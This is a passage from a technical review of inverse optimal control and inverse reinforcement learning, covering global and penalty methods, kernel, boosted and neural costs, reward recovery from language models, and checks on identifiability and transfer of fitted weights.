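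The analyst knows V only at weights for which the planner has run. Dempe, Harder, Mehlitz and Wachsmuth published a global method for this problem in 2019. Mefo Kue, Mehlitz and Raasch (2026) explain in *A penalty-type method for relaxed inverse optimal control problems* that the method replaces V with a piecewise linear function that lies above it. This loosens the constraint, so the solution gives a lower bound on the true fitting error. The loosened problem splits into convex pieces that a solver can handle one at a time, and further planning runs tighten the approximation. The method takes a lot of computation and is feasible only for a small number of unknown parameters.

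Mefo Kue and colleagues propose a cheaper method that gives up the global guarantee. Like Yu and Wang, they first allow an excess cost of up to ε. Without this allowance no trajectory satisfies the constraint with room to spare, since excess cost is never negative, and the regularity conditions that solvers depend on fail everywhere. In the jug example, an allowance of 0.01 lets the fitted position move from 1 to 0.949, while w stays at 0. Their algorithm then repeats four steps:

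1. Hold the parameters fixed and find the trajectory that minimises the fitting error plus α times the cost.
2. Run the planner once with the same parameters and compute the excess cost of that trajectory.
3. Stop if the excess is at most ε. Otherwise, increase α by 30 per cent if the amount above ε has not shrunk by at least a tenth.
4. Move the parameters one gradient step, and bring them back into their permitted range if necessary.

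They prove that α stays bounded and that, with a small enough step size, the limit points are stationary points of the relaxed problem. They tested the method on a physical system spread over a square, with two unknown numbers describing the state that the controller aims for. The correct value of both was 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the method returned 0.294 and 0.092 after 10 seconds. With ε = 10⁻⁸, it returned 0.300 and 0.301 after 22 seconds and 85 iterations.

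These results show that the method takes little computation, but they don't show how it performs when there are several minima. The planning problem was convex and had exactly one solution for any parameters, and the unknowns defined a target instead of weighting features. The method also needs the derivative of V, which exists everywhere in their setting. In the jug example, V has no derivative at the answer, w = 0, because its slope jumps there from 1 to −1.

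### Certificates of a global minimum

An analyst can also search for the weights and a proof of global optimality at the same time. In the jug example, this means finding w and a number c such that E(x; w) ≥ c for every x, with E(0.9; w) − c as small as possible. The constraint and the objective are both linear in w and c, so the fit is convex even though the energy has two minima. The solution is w = 0 and c = 0, and the proof is that (x² − 1)² is a square, so it can't be negative. The remaining gap of 0.036 is the excess cost from before.

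Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, do the same for trajectories, with a function v(x) of the state in place of c. They require the cost per unit of time plus the rate of change of v to be non-negative for every permitted state and control, and v to be at most zero at the goal. Integrating the first condition along any permitted trajectory to the goal shows that the trajectory's total cost is at least the value of v at its starting point. A demonstration whose cost equals that bound is therefore globally optimal. The first condition is a relaxed form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which describes the optimal remaining cost.

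To make the search practical, they use polynomials and prove non-negativity by writing expressions in terms of sums of squares, which a convex solver can do. The guarantee still holds when the dynamics and constraints are non-convex, but the size of the computation grows quickly. They report that five variables and polynomials of degree 10 took a reasonable amount of time and memory, but an arm with four joints already has eight state variables and four controls.

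Bečanović and colleagues (2022) study how close a global minimiser of the planning problem can come to the recording under any choice of weights. A local search gives an upper bound on that distance. To get a lower bound, they replace each product of unknowns with a new variable and keep only convex conditions on these variables. If the lower bound exceeds the acceptable error, the feature list is inadequate, and searching further over weights will not help.

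One test used five quadratic features of a two-dimensional position and 100 noisy recordings. The lower bound averaged 3.78, and the local search found 4.09, which matched the true distance. Inverse KKT gave positions 6.98 away on average. The lower bound is close enough to be useful, though the example is very small.

This method certifies the search over weights but assumes that the planning problem is convex. For strictly convex quadratic features without constraints, they prove that the set of possible global minimisers is connected, so a continuous path within the set joins any two minimisers. In the jug example, the set has a gap from −1 to 1. The global minimiser nearest to 0.9 is still easy to find by eye, but their convex conditions no longer describe the set.

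### Fitting the planner that will be used

A robot engineer may not need a global minimum, only weights that make a particular planner produce good motions. A search without derivatives can look for these weights directly, even if the planner's output jumps as the weights change. Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues took this approach in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control* (2015). They used CMA-ES, which draws random sets of weights, keeps the better ones and adapts the next draw to them. For each set, they ran the planner and measured how far points on the robot's arm and hand were from the demonstration.

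The robot had seven arm joints and four hand joints, and the search fitted up to 25 parameters, some of which entered the cost nonlinearly. In one experiment people sketched 24 hand paths around a cylindrical obstacle for each of two styles of motion. Parameters learned from some of the sketches did better on the rest than random parameters or parameters learned for the other style. In another experiment people demonstrated only where to grasp 60 cm objects, and the planned grasps came within a few millimetres of the demonstrated ones.

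Doerr and colleagues got similar results when they started the parameter search from different ranges, and a more global version of the search did not clearly improve them. This suggests that the search was not getting badly stuck, but it does not show that each plan was a global minimum, because their planner is a local solver. They do not guarantee that the search finds the best parameters, and it has to compute a plan for every demonstration to evaluate each candidate.

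The fitted weights also depend on the planner. In the jug example, this method gives 0.684 with a planner that starts at 1 and a value just below −1.54 with one that starts at −1. Each can be a reasonable setting for its own planner, but neither reliably describes the person. An engineer who changes the solver or its starting guess should refit the weights.

Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, formalize this dependence by adding a selection map to the problem. A selection map is a rule, such as "go downhill from x = 1", that picks one solution when the planning problem has several. This makes the plan a definite function of the weights, and the analyst knows which function the fit refers to.

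Arbel and Mairal also extend implicit differentiation to some cases where the matrix in the usual formula is not invertible. For example, the cost (a + b − w)² is zero at every point on a line, and the matrix is not invertible because the cost is flat along that line. Yet a solver that goes straight downhill from (0, 0) always stops at (w/2, w/2), which changes smoothly with w. They show that methods that differentiate through the solver's steps solve these redefined problems approximately, and they give a simple correction for the error from stopping early.

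No selection rule can remove the jump in the jug example. Only the right-hand valley exists below w = −1.54, and only the left-hand valley exists above w = 1.54, so every rule has to switch valleys somewhere between those weights. The analyst can choose a rule that switches far from the weights of interest, and should record which valley each plan is in during the fit.

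## Replacing chosen features with a learned cost

All the fits so far depend on a list of features that the analyst wrote down. When that list is inadequate, the analyst can revise it by hand or let an algorithm learn the cost from more basic measurements, such as positions, speeds or camera images. Kernel costs allow a much longer feature list and keep the fit convex. Boosted costs add learned features one at a time. Neural networks are the most flexible, but their fit is not convex in the parameters. All three make the cost harder to interpret and increase the number of costs that fit the same demonstrations.

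### A learned cost still adds up over time

Most of these methods learn a cost for a single time step and add it up along the trajectory. Such a sum cannot express every preference between whole trajectories, however flexible the cost per step is.

The walker's three paths home have total length and risk of (1, 9) for A, (9, 1) for B and (6, 6) for C, and no weighted sum of these totals makes C the best. Suppose that A is a single stretch with a risk of 9, B is nine stretches with a risk of 1/9 each, and C is six stretches with a risk of 1 each. A nonlinear cost function could assign 10 to a stretch with a risk of 9, 1.2 to a risk of 1, and 1 to a risk of 1/9. The totals are then 10 for A, 9 for B and 7.2 for C, so C has the lowest cost. This works because the nonlinear function replaces total risk with a longer list of features, the number of stretches at each level of risk.

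Suppose instead that the walker dislikes hills and traffic, and that the same totals count hilly stretches and busy stretches. If all hilly stretches have the same features, and so do all busy ones, then any function of those features, even a very large neural network, gives one number for every hilly stretch and one for every busy stretch. The cost of a path is again a weighted sum of the two totals, so C can't have the lowest cost.

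The analyst can get around this by adding running counts of hilly and busy stretches to the state. A cost added on the last stretch can then be any function of the totals. But if each count runs from 0 to 9, the planner has 100 times as many states to search.

*Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) describes the same limit on real maps. A person draws a route across uniform grass that stays very far from some obstacles. Every square of grass has the same features, so under any positive cost a shorter route across the grass has a lower total cost. The learning algorithm responds by repeatedly lowering the cost of grass, which worsens its fit to other routes. Ratliff and colleagues reduce this effect by rescaling the counts of squares on the planned and demonstrated routes before comparing them, so that a route can't pull costs down just by being long. Rescaling protects the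 fit to other routes but doesn't explain why the person stayed so far from the obstacles. Adding each square's distance from the nearest obstacle as a feature might explain it.

### Kernel costs

A kernel κ(s, s′) measures how similar two situations are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖s − s′‖²), is 1 when the situations are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Such a kernel equals a dot product φ(s)·φ(s′) between two feature vectors, which may be infinitely long. A cost that is linear in these features can be a very complicated function of the situation, but it is still linear in the weights, so the excess cost is still convex.

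The representer theorem makes it possible to compute with infinitely many weights. Suppose the fit penalises the squared length of w and otherwise depends on w only through the products w·φ(sᵢ) at N recorded situations. Split w into a combination of the vectors φ(sᵢ) and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder changes none of the products but makes w longer, so the best w has no remainder. Therefore

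w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(sᵢ), and w·φ(s) = Σᵢ αᵢκ(sᵢ, s).

The analyst needs only the N coefficients αᵢ and never has to write out the features.

Long, Ok and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization*, applied this to recordings of simulated robots that hop, walk or run. The recordings come from D4RL, a public benchmark, and cover an expert and a medium-skilled controller for each robot. In the version they tested, the cost of action u in situation s is ‖u‖² + 2f(s)·u, where f is the kernel function to be learned. They used 5,000 or 10,000 recorded steps per task and fitted a version without the kernel to the same data. For comparison, they quote published results for two programs that copy actions directly and learned from a million steps. The scores are on the benchmark's normalised scale:

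| Task | No kernel | Kernel | Direct copying (two programs) | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 31.8 | 109.9 | 111.5; 109.0 | 108.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 20.6 | 50.2 | 30.0; 29.0 | 47.2 |
| Walker, expert | 0.9 | 108.5 | 56.0; 125.7 | 107.1 |
| Walker, medium | 0.0 | 74.6 | 11.4; 6.6 | 68.1 |
| Cheetah, expert | −1.7 | 84.4 | 105.2; 107.0 | 88.1 |
| Cheetah, medium | −3.1 | 39.0 | 36.6; 36.1 | 40.7 |

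The kernel clearly improves the model, which fails without it. The comparison with direct copying is less conclusive because Long and colleagues trained on different slices of the recordings in different tasks, which may have affected the results. In a separate test, replacing the Gaussian kernel with a Laplacian one raised the score on the medium cheetah task from 32 to 52 but lowered it on most of the other tasks. The method also needs up to 256 gigabytes of memory for 100,000 steps and uses the whole training set for every new decision.

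A bigger problem is that the learned cost doesn't isolate what the demonstrator cares about. When no limit on the action is active, the action that minimises ‖u‖² + 2f(s)·u is −f(s), and the excess cost of a recorded action û is ‖û + f(s)‖². Minimising the excess cost is then a regression that predicts actions from situations. For the one-state regulator with K = 0.9, the fit would give f(x) = 0.9x. If each command then moved the hand only half as far, minimising this cost would still give u = −0.9x, and the hand would close 45 per cent of the gap per step. The cost with weights on distance and effort predicts 73 per cent, as calculated earlier, although both costs fit the original recordings perfectly. The cause is evaluating each action separately, not the kernel. The learned function therefore mixes the cost of an action with the cost of everything that follows.

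### Boosted costs

Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call their method LEARCH. It keeps the planner from maximum margin planning but builds the cost in rounds:

1. On each training map, subtract the loss from the current cost and plan a route.
2. Label the squares on the planned route +1 and those on the demonstrated route −1.
3. Train a standard regression method to predict the labels from the features of the squares.
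4. Add a small multiple of the resulting function to the logarithm of the cost.

The cost therefore rises for terrain that only the planner chose and falls for terrain that only the person chose. Where the two routes cross the same kind of terrain equally often, the labels cancel. Working with the logarithm of the cost keeps the cost positive and lets it vary over a much wider range. On one map whose only features were blurred versions of a grey satellite image, an ordinary linear cost led to routes that only minimised distance. With the exponential of a linear cost, the planner learned within six rounds to imitate the expert well.

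Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, had already extended maximum margin planning in this way, but they had to solve a linear margin problem in each round to keep the costs positive. LEARCH is simpler and converges faster. Its objective is convex in the costs of the individual squares, but the costs that a limited set of regressors can produce in this way don't generally form a convex set, so the search may not find the best of them.

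Ratliff and colleagues tested LEARCH on Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle that planned long routes from satellite and aerial data. Regression trees and neural networks often fitted the training routes better than a linear function but did worse on new routes. The best overall choice was a mostly linear function. Whenever rounds of linear fitting stopped helping, the researchers fitted one small regression tree and added it to the feature list, so that later linear rounds could adjust its weight. They note that the result resembles the costs engineers write by hand, which combine a linear formula with a few special cases.

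On new routes across a site of about 60 square kilometres, the average loss was 0.551 with the learned cost and 0.675 with a hand-tuned one. Crusher used LEARCH maps for more than 600 km of monitored driving. In two side-by-side tests, it drove slightly further with the learned map than with the engineered one, but the total cost of the terrain it crossed was 23 per cent lower in one test and 15 per cent lower in the other. The terrain costs came from Crusher's own sensors, through a system that engineers had tuned by hand, so the tests measure agreement with those engineers as well as safety.

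### Neural costs and guided cost learning

A neural network can learn its own features, but fitting its parameters is no longer a convex problem. Suppose the cost of passing the jug at x is v₁max(0, a₁x) + v₂max(0, a₂x), which is a network with two hidden units. With a = (1, −1) and v = (1, 3), the cost rises by 1 per decimetre on the right and 3 on the left. Swapping the two units gives a = (−1, 1) and v = (3, 1), which is the same cost. Halfway between these two settings, both entries of a are zero, so the cost is zero everywhere. In a convex problem, the halfway point would fit at least as well as the two settings, but here it fits worse because a cost of zero can't explain any preference.

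The maximum-entropy model also needs its normalising constant Z, which a grid can't supply for a robot with many joints and unknown dynamics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from trajectories that the robot actually produced. If the robot's controller generates trajectory τ with probability density q(τ), then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ),

where c is the cost and the sum is over M sampled trajectories. The terms of this sum are the importance weights. Suppose two reaches have the same cost, but the controller makes the first one nine times out of ten. The model should expect them equally often, and dividing by q corrects the imbalance. The correction fails if the second reach never occurs in the samples, which happens in 35 per cent of batches of ten. Finn and colleagues therefore keep changing the controller so that it samples the trajectories that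 matter under the current cost:

1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller on the robot and add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
3. Update the cost by taking maximum-entropy gradient steps on small batches. Each step lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples in proportion to their importance weights.
4. Fit local linear dynamics to the new samples, and use them to improve the controller under the new cost. Limit how much it can change, and reward it for staying varied.
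5. Return to step 2, and keep both the cost and the controller at the end.

In step 3, each batch of samples must also include some demonstrations. Otherwise, the network could keep lowering the cost around the demonstrations indefinitely without increasing the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened. They also penalise costs that change abruptly along a trajectory, because a network with thousands of parameters can easily overfit about 25 demonstrations.

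The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed robot, after people had guided its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate in a dish rack. A hand-written cost made the robot move so aggressively that a plate cracked. The robot succeeded every time with guided cost learning, and never with an older sampling method that did not adapt its controller.

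The second task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate with a camera. The robot succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials when it learned the cost and the controller together for each new cup position. When the researchers kept a learned cost and trained a new controller on it, the success rate was 34 per cent. The robot never succeeded with a cost that lacked the neural network's hidden layers.

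These experiments, now ten years old, showed that a real robot could learn a neural cost from a modest number of trials. However, the pouring cost did not transfer well on its own, so it lost its main advantage over copying actions. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost on such tasks, which is sensible for a robot but doesn't help someone who wants to know the cost.

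### Classification followed by regression

Guided cost learning fits the cost and the behaviour together, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates these tasks. If π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, then log π(a|s) can serve as the reward. The exponentials of these rewards add up to one in every state, so every future state has a value of zero under the maximum-entropy model. The agent's choices then depend only on the immediate reward and match the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly. Training an ordinary classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions therefore solves the fitting problem without any planning.

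This reward only restates the behaviour, as the cost (u + Kx)² did for the regulator. Many other rewards produce the same behaviour, so the analyst must add a fact that the recordings don't contain. The simplest is that some reference action a₀, such as doing nothing, always has a reward of zero. The method, GenPQR, then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to estimate log π(a|s).
2. Find a function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + γE[Q(s′, a₀)], where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Start with Q = 0 and repeatedly use regression to predict the right-hand side from s and a.
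3. Set the reward to r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).

For example, suppose that at each time step a hand beside the cup grasps with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits. Grasping ends the task, while waiting has a reward of zero and changes nothing. With γ = 0.9, Q is ln 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −16.1 for waiting and ln 0.8 = −0.2 for grasping, so the reward for grasping is 15.9. With γ = 0.5, the same behaviour implies a reward of 3.0. A patient person loses little by waiting one more step, so if they still tend to grasp at once, the reward must be large. We can't tell from the recordings which discount factor is right.

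The 2025 work compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that also relies on a reference action but uses only the recordings of that action in one of its steps. In simulations with known rewards, 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The gap widened when there were more actions to choose from. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

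*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also proves that the extra fact is sometimes unnecessary. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, every reward that explains the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so log π is enough to rank them. The choice of reward matters when the dynamics change, so predicting behaviour in a new environment depends on an assumption that fitting the old recordings better can't test.

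Benechehab and colleagues use a bilevel problem to learn rewards from data that need not describe behaviour. In the inner problem, they train a model to maximise a reward. In the outer problem, they choose the reward so that the trained model gives the data a high probability. Their reward is −(ŷ − y)ᵀU(ŷ − y), where ŷ is the model's output, y is the recorded answer and U is a learned matrix. For Gaussian data, they prove that the best U is proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance, so the reward penalises errors less in directions where the data are noisier.

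For more general models, they find U by implicit differentiation. When they trained models this way to predict the motion of the simulated cheetah robot, the mean squared error was 1.8 to 2.3, compared with 4.3 to 5.4 under ordinary maximum likelihood. However, the predicted probabilities were considerably worse. The learned reward also can't score an output without the recorded answer, so it can be used to train a model but doesn't reveal what a demonstrator wants.

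### Rewards recovered from language models

Developers often train language models with a reward, so researchers can treat a trained model as a demonstrator and test whether they can recover a reward they already know. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward that had to score non-toxic text above toxic text. Mistakes carried a double penalty, as in Ng and Russell's program.

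The new reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model computes internally for a piece of text. The features are therefore learned, but the researchers freeze them and fit only the weights, which keeps this last step linear. On 500 test sentences, the recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic text with an accuracy of 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. The researchers also trained the original models again with the recovered reward and measured how often they produced toxic text:

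| Model | Before training | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward is about as useful as the original, although for the larger model neither achieved much. This is weaker evidence that the method can discover an unknown objective, because each round of fitting used 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences, so the researchers had already specified which distinction to look for. The demonstrations did matter, since accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when its original training had gone badly. But to find an unexpected objective, an auditor would need comparisons that don't assume what the objective is.

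Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight recovered rewards that classified text about equally well but differed in how strongly they punished toxic text or rewarded harmless text. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the rewards, but it is a weakness for an auditor who wants to know what the model's training rewarded.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep the linear reward but estimate a probability distribution over its weights. They start with a broad Gaussian and update it with pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original. The probability that the first output is better is 1/(1 + exp(−αΔ)), where Δ is the difference in reward and α is a constant. They add the data in rounds and check that the distribution narrows. They also insert irrelevant keywords into prompts. This should make a sound reward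 less certain, and it can expose a reward that relies on a shortcut.

Both checks are useful, but a narrower distribution doesn't show that the features are right, because more data can also narrow the distribution when the features are wrong. Bou and colleagues also approximate the distribution by treating the weights as independent. This can hide the most common kind of ambiguity, in which raising one weight and lowering another leaves the behaviour almost unchanged.

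Others recover rewards to train better models. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for every token, or piece of a word, from examples of expert reasoning. As the paper points out, recovering a reward has an advantage over copying the expert directly, because a developer can combine the reward with others, such as a penalty for long-winded reasoning. The developer must still find the right size for that penalty by trial and error, since the expert's behaviour alone doesn't fix the scale of the recovered reward.

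### Deciding whether the better fit is worth it

A learned cost is easiest to justify when the analyst has many varied demonstrations and wants predictions in new places under the same dynamics. Crusher's route planning met both conditions, but a mostly linear cost still did best there. A learned cost is much harder to justify for a scientist with twenty recordings of reaching. In their simulations, Finn and colleagues used up to 16,000 parameters with 20 to 32 demonstrations, and nobody could treat parameters fitted that way as measurements of what a person values.

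*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) is another option for analysts who need a reward that is both flexible and readable. A language model writes the reward as a computer program, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises the programs that best explain the expert's trajectories. Sapora and colleagues report accurate rewards on simulated robots, navigation tasks with written instructions and the control of Android phones. A person can read the program and test it line by line. But the search is not convex, and readable code can still be wrong. A program might reward being near a cup when the expert cared about the table the cup always stood on.

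It makes sense to start with the linear fit and add learned features one at a time, keeping each only if it improves predictions in scenes held out from the fit. The analyst should also train a policy on the same data to copy the demonstrated actions directly. If the learned cost does no better than this policy when the dynamics change, it describes the behaviour in a more complicated way without explaining it.

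## Checking the recovered weights

A fitting method returns weights even when the recordings can't determine them. The easiest check uses only the matrices from the fit and shows whether other weights would have fitted equally well. Testing the weights' predictions requires new recordings, and testing the assumed link between cost and behaviour may require information that no recording contains.

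### Could other weights fit as well?

Behaviour doesn't determine the scale of a cost, so an analyst comparing two people should compare ratios of weights. This also matters in maximum-entropy fits, where the person who behaves more consistently would otherwise seem to care more about everything.

Redundant features are harder to notice. Suppose we describe the two-move reach by its effort, u₁² + u₂², and its unevenness, (u₁ − u₂)². Because the moves add up to 10 cm, unevenness always equals twice the effort minus 100. A weight of 1 on unevenness therefore has the same effect as a weight of 2 on effort. Recording longer reaches would change the 100 but would not remove the redundancy.

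The maximum-entropy fitting objective is flat along such combinations of weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with linear features, two sets of weights produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ along a flat direction. They also prove that the flat directions are the same at every set of weights, so an analyst can look for them before recording any demonstrations, for example by computing the objective's matrix of second derivatives with all the weights set to zero.

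Directions that are almost flat do depend on the weights. In the three-reach example with 20 slow, 60 medium and 20 fast reaches, the matrix has eigenvalues of 2.20 and 0.04. By the usual large-sample formula, the fitted weights of 1.10 and 2.20 have standard errors of 0.20 and 0.44, nearly 20 per cent of each weight. But the errors are strongly positively correlated, so the ratio of 2.0 has a standard error of only about 7 per cent. Any third feature would add an exactly flat direction, because three frequencies determine only two log-ratios.

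Requiring the demonstration to be exactly optimal also leaves a range of possible weights. In the 2022 study by Bečanović and colleagues, the weights that make a given position optimal form a polytope, a region with flat sides. One of their examples has five features of a three-dimensional position, so the three slope equations and the sum-to-one rule generally leave one of the five weights free. A linear program can find the smallest and largest value of each weight in the polytope. Reporting these ranges is more honest than reporting only the single set of weights that a solver happens to return.

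### Recordings that stop early

The data may cover only part of a movement, either because the hand left the camera's view or because the analyst cut a long recording into windows, as Lin and colleagues do. The person's moves during that part still depend on what comes after it, and a fit that ignores this returns the wrong weights.

Take the one-state regulator with K = 0.5, for which the true ratio q/r is 0.5. The camera records two moves, from 10 cm to 5 and then to 2.5. If the analyst treats the second move as the last, the KKT equations, divided by 2, are

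7.5q − 5r = 0 for the first move and 2.5q − 2.5r = 0 for the second.

The two equations imply ratios of 0.67 and 1, and inverse KKT with the sum-to-one rule returns 0.71. The remedy is to add one unknown, p, to both equations to represent the effect of the final recorded position on later costs. Subtracting the second equation from the first then gives 5q = 2.5r, so q/r = 0.5, the correct value.

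Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, generalise this remedy. They collect the equations in a recovery matrix, which has one row for each recorded control value and one column for each weight and each state variable. The extra columns are for the unknown effects of the future. With k features and d state variables, the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations it contains, separates three cases:

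- A rank of k + d − 1 means that the weights are unique up to scale.
- A lower rank means that other weights may fit too.
- A rank of k + d means that no weights fit, so the feature list is probably incomplete.

In the example, two features and one state variable require a rank of 2, which two moves provide. Under a mild condition on the dynamics, recording for longer never lowers the rank. However, if the feature list can explain the same complete trajectory in two ways, the rank never reaches k + d − 1, however long the recording is. Adding features as a precaution can therefore make the weights impossible to recover.

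With noisy data the matrix almost always has full rank, so Jin and colleagues use its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. If the smallest singular value is close to zero, some set of weights fits well, and if the second smallest is also much larger, no other set does. They accept a fit when the second smallest is at least 100 times the smallest.

One test of the idea used a linear system with two state variables, one control and a 100-step optimal trajectory. The true weights were 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169. Ordinary KKT fitting needed 25 recorded steps to recover them when the recording began at step 1, and 60 when it began at step 3. When the recording began at step 6 or later, the estimate stayed at 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 until the recording reached the end of the trajectory, so an analyst who watched it settle would have trusted the wrong weights.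 The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 steps. The data were noise-free, though. The system had almost come to rest by step 10, so real sensors would have recorded little but noise in the later windows.

On a simulated two-joint arm, the average recording length the method required rose from 65 steps to 289 as the noise grew a hundredfold, and the error in the weights stayed below 0.2 per cent. Adding four irrelevant features at the middle noise level raised the length from 101 steps to 414 and the error to 0.32 per cent. The largest noise was about 0.06 degrees on the joint angles, below the 0.1 degrees that caused large errors in earlier tests of inverse KKT.

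### Costs that differ by a potential

A Markov decision process allows another ambiguity when the cost can take any value for each state and action. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called a potential, and define a new cost

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory, each −γΦ(s′) cancels the potential added at the next step. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so every course of action from that state becomes more or less costly by the same amount.

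Kang proves that the new cost produces exactly the same entropy-regularised behaviour, and credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with the converse, that no other costs do. So even with unlimited data and known dynamics, discount factor and noise model, an analyst can recover the cost from behaviour only up to a function of the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 40 unknown costs but the choice probabilities give only 30 independent ratios, so 10 numbers remain free.

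Suppose a hand is either away from a cup or at the cup, and at each step it can wait or move to the other place. The true cost is 1 for each step that starts away from the cup, plus 2 for each move. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 away from the cup and 0 at the cup gives:

| Place and action | True cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| Away, wait | 1 | 2 |
| Away, move to the cup | 3 | 13 |
| At the cup, wait | 0 | 0 |
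| At the cup, move away | 2 | −7 |

Under the new cost, leaving the cup seems attractive, but the hand then has to either wait at a cost of 2 per step or return at a cost of 13, so the behaviour doesn't change.

In a second environment, a barrier beside the cup keeps the hand in place when it tries to leave. No amount of data from the first environment could separate the two costs, but here they lead to opposite predictions. The model predicts an attempt to leave on 12 per cent of steps under the true cost and on 99.9 per cent under the new cost, where each push against the barrier now earns 7 and has no later cost.

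Recordings with the barrier therefore help. In this example, the costs that fit both environments differ only by a constant that is the same everywhere. Restricting the features can help just as much. If the analyst knows that the cost consists of a weight on being away and a weight on moving, the recordings without the barrier determine both weights, since no potential except zero keeps the cost in that form. This advantage of a short feature list depends on assuming that the list is right.

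Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, is designed to separate reward from potential using the data. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from a learning agent's, and the classifier's score is built from a reward plus a difference of potentials. Kang shows that, under deterministic dynamics, perfect training recovers only the logarithms of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. Separating the reward from the potential also requires that the reward depend only on the state and that the states be suitably connected. If any of these conditions fails, the split between reward and potential remains ambiguous.

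A reward that changes over time is harder still to identify, because the potential can differ at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, write all the rewards that fit a policy as the solutions of a set of linear equations, then pick one by a stated preference. If the preference is for the reward that changes least often, they can find it exactly in polynomial time. On a 5 by 5 grid with 50 time steps and five true changes, the method found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 with a million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. Few studies of people could collect close to that much data.

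### Predicting new movements

Bečanović and colleagues point out that the threshold for a small KKT residual varies widely between problems and even within one problem. The first test of prediction is therefore to solve the planning problem again with the fitted weights and compare the result with the recording, as recommended earlier for inverse KKT. A large distance between the two may only mean that the planner converged to another minimum. The weights should then predict movements that were not used in the fit, first from new starting positions and then under changed dynamics.

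Weights can pass the test of new starts and fail the test of new dynamics. Return to the hand that rests between 0 and a light at y, and let the cost be

ax² + bτ² + (x − y)²,

where a is the weight on distance from rest and b is the weight on the squared torque τ needed to hold the arm there. If the torque is equal to x in suitable units, the best position is y/(1 + a + b). A hand at 1 with the light at 2 shows that a + b = 1. Every pair of weights with that sum also predicts correctly that the hand will go to 2 when the light moves to 4, and will continue to be right wherever the light goes.

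If a spring strapped to the arm then triples the torque, the best position becomes y/(1 + a + 9b). For a light at 2, someone who cares only about distance from rest still goes to 1, while someone who cares only about torque goes to 0.2. If the person goes to 0.4, neither prediction holds, but the new recording supplies the missing equation, and the two recordings together give a = 5/8 and b = 3/8. The analyst should let the person practise with the spring first, because early movements may reflect a wrong guess about its strength.

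Shehab and colleagues ran a transfer test of this kind. They learned rewards on an open grid, then used them to plan on two other grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. The score is the log-likelihood of trajectories from the truly optimal policy, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
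| Reward with the fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Constant maximum-entropy reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Reward with randomly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |

Copying the old policy beat the constant reward on both grids and beat the drifting reward on the grid with barriers, so learning a reward does not guarantee good transfer. The constant reward could not represent the true reward, which changed over time. The winning method had an advantage here because it favors rewards built from few features, and the true reward had only two.

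### What fits to human movement show

Researchers had proposed many costs for reaching, and most agreed with the data. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) addressed this identifiability problem in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*. Ordinary experiments use a point as the target, which fixes where the hand ends up whatever the person's cost is. Berret and colleagues let people choose where on a larger target to finish, so the end point also carried information about the cost. A mix of two features reproduced the average movements best: the absolute work done by the joint torques, which measures mechanical energy, and the squared joint acceleration, which measures smoothness.

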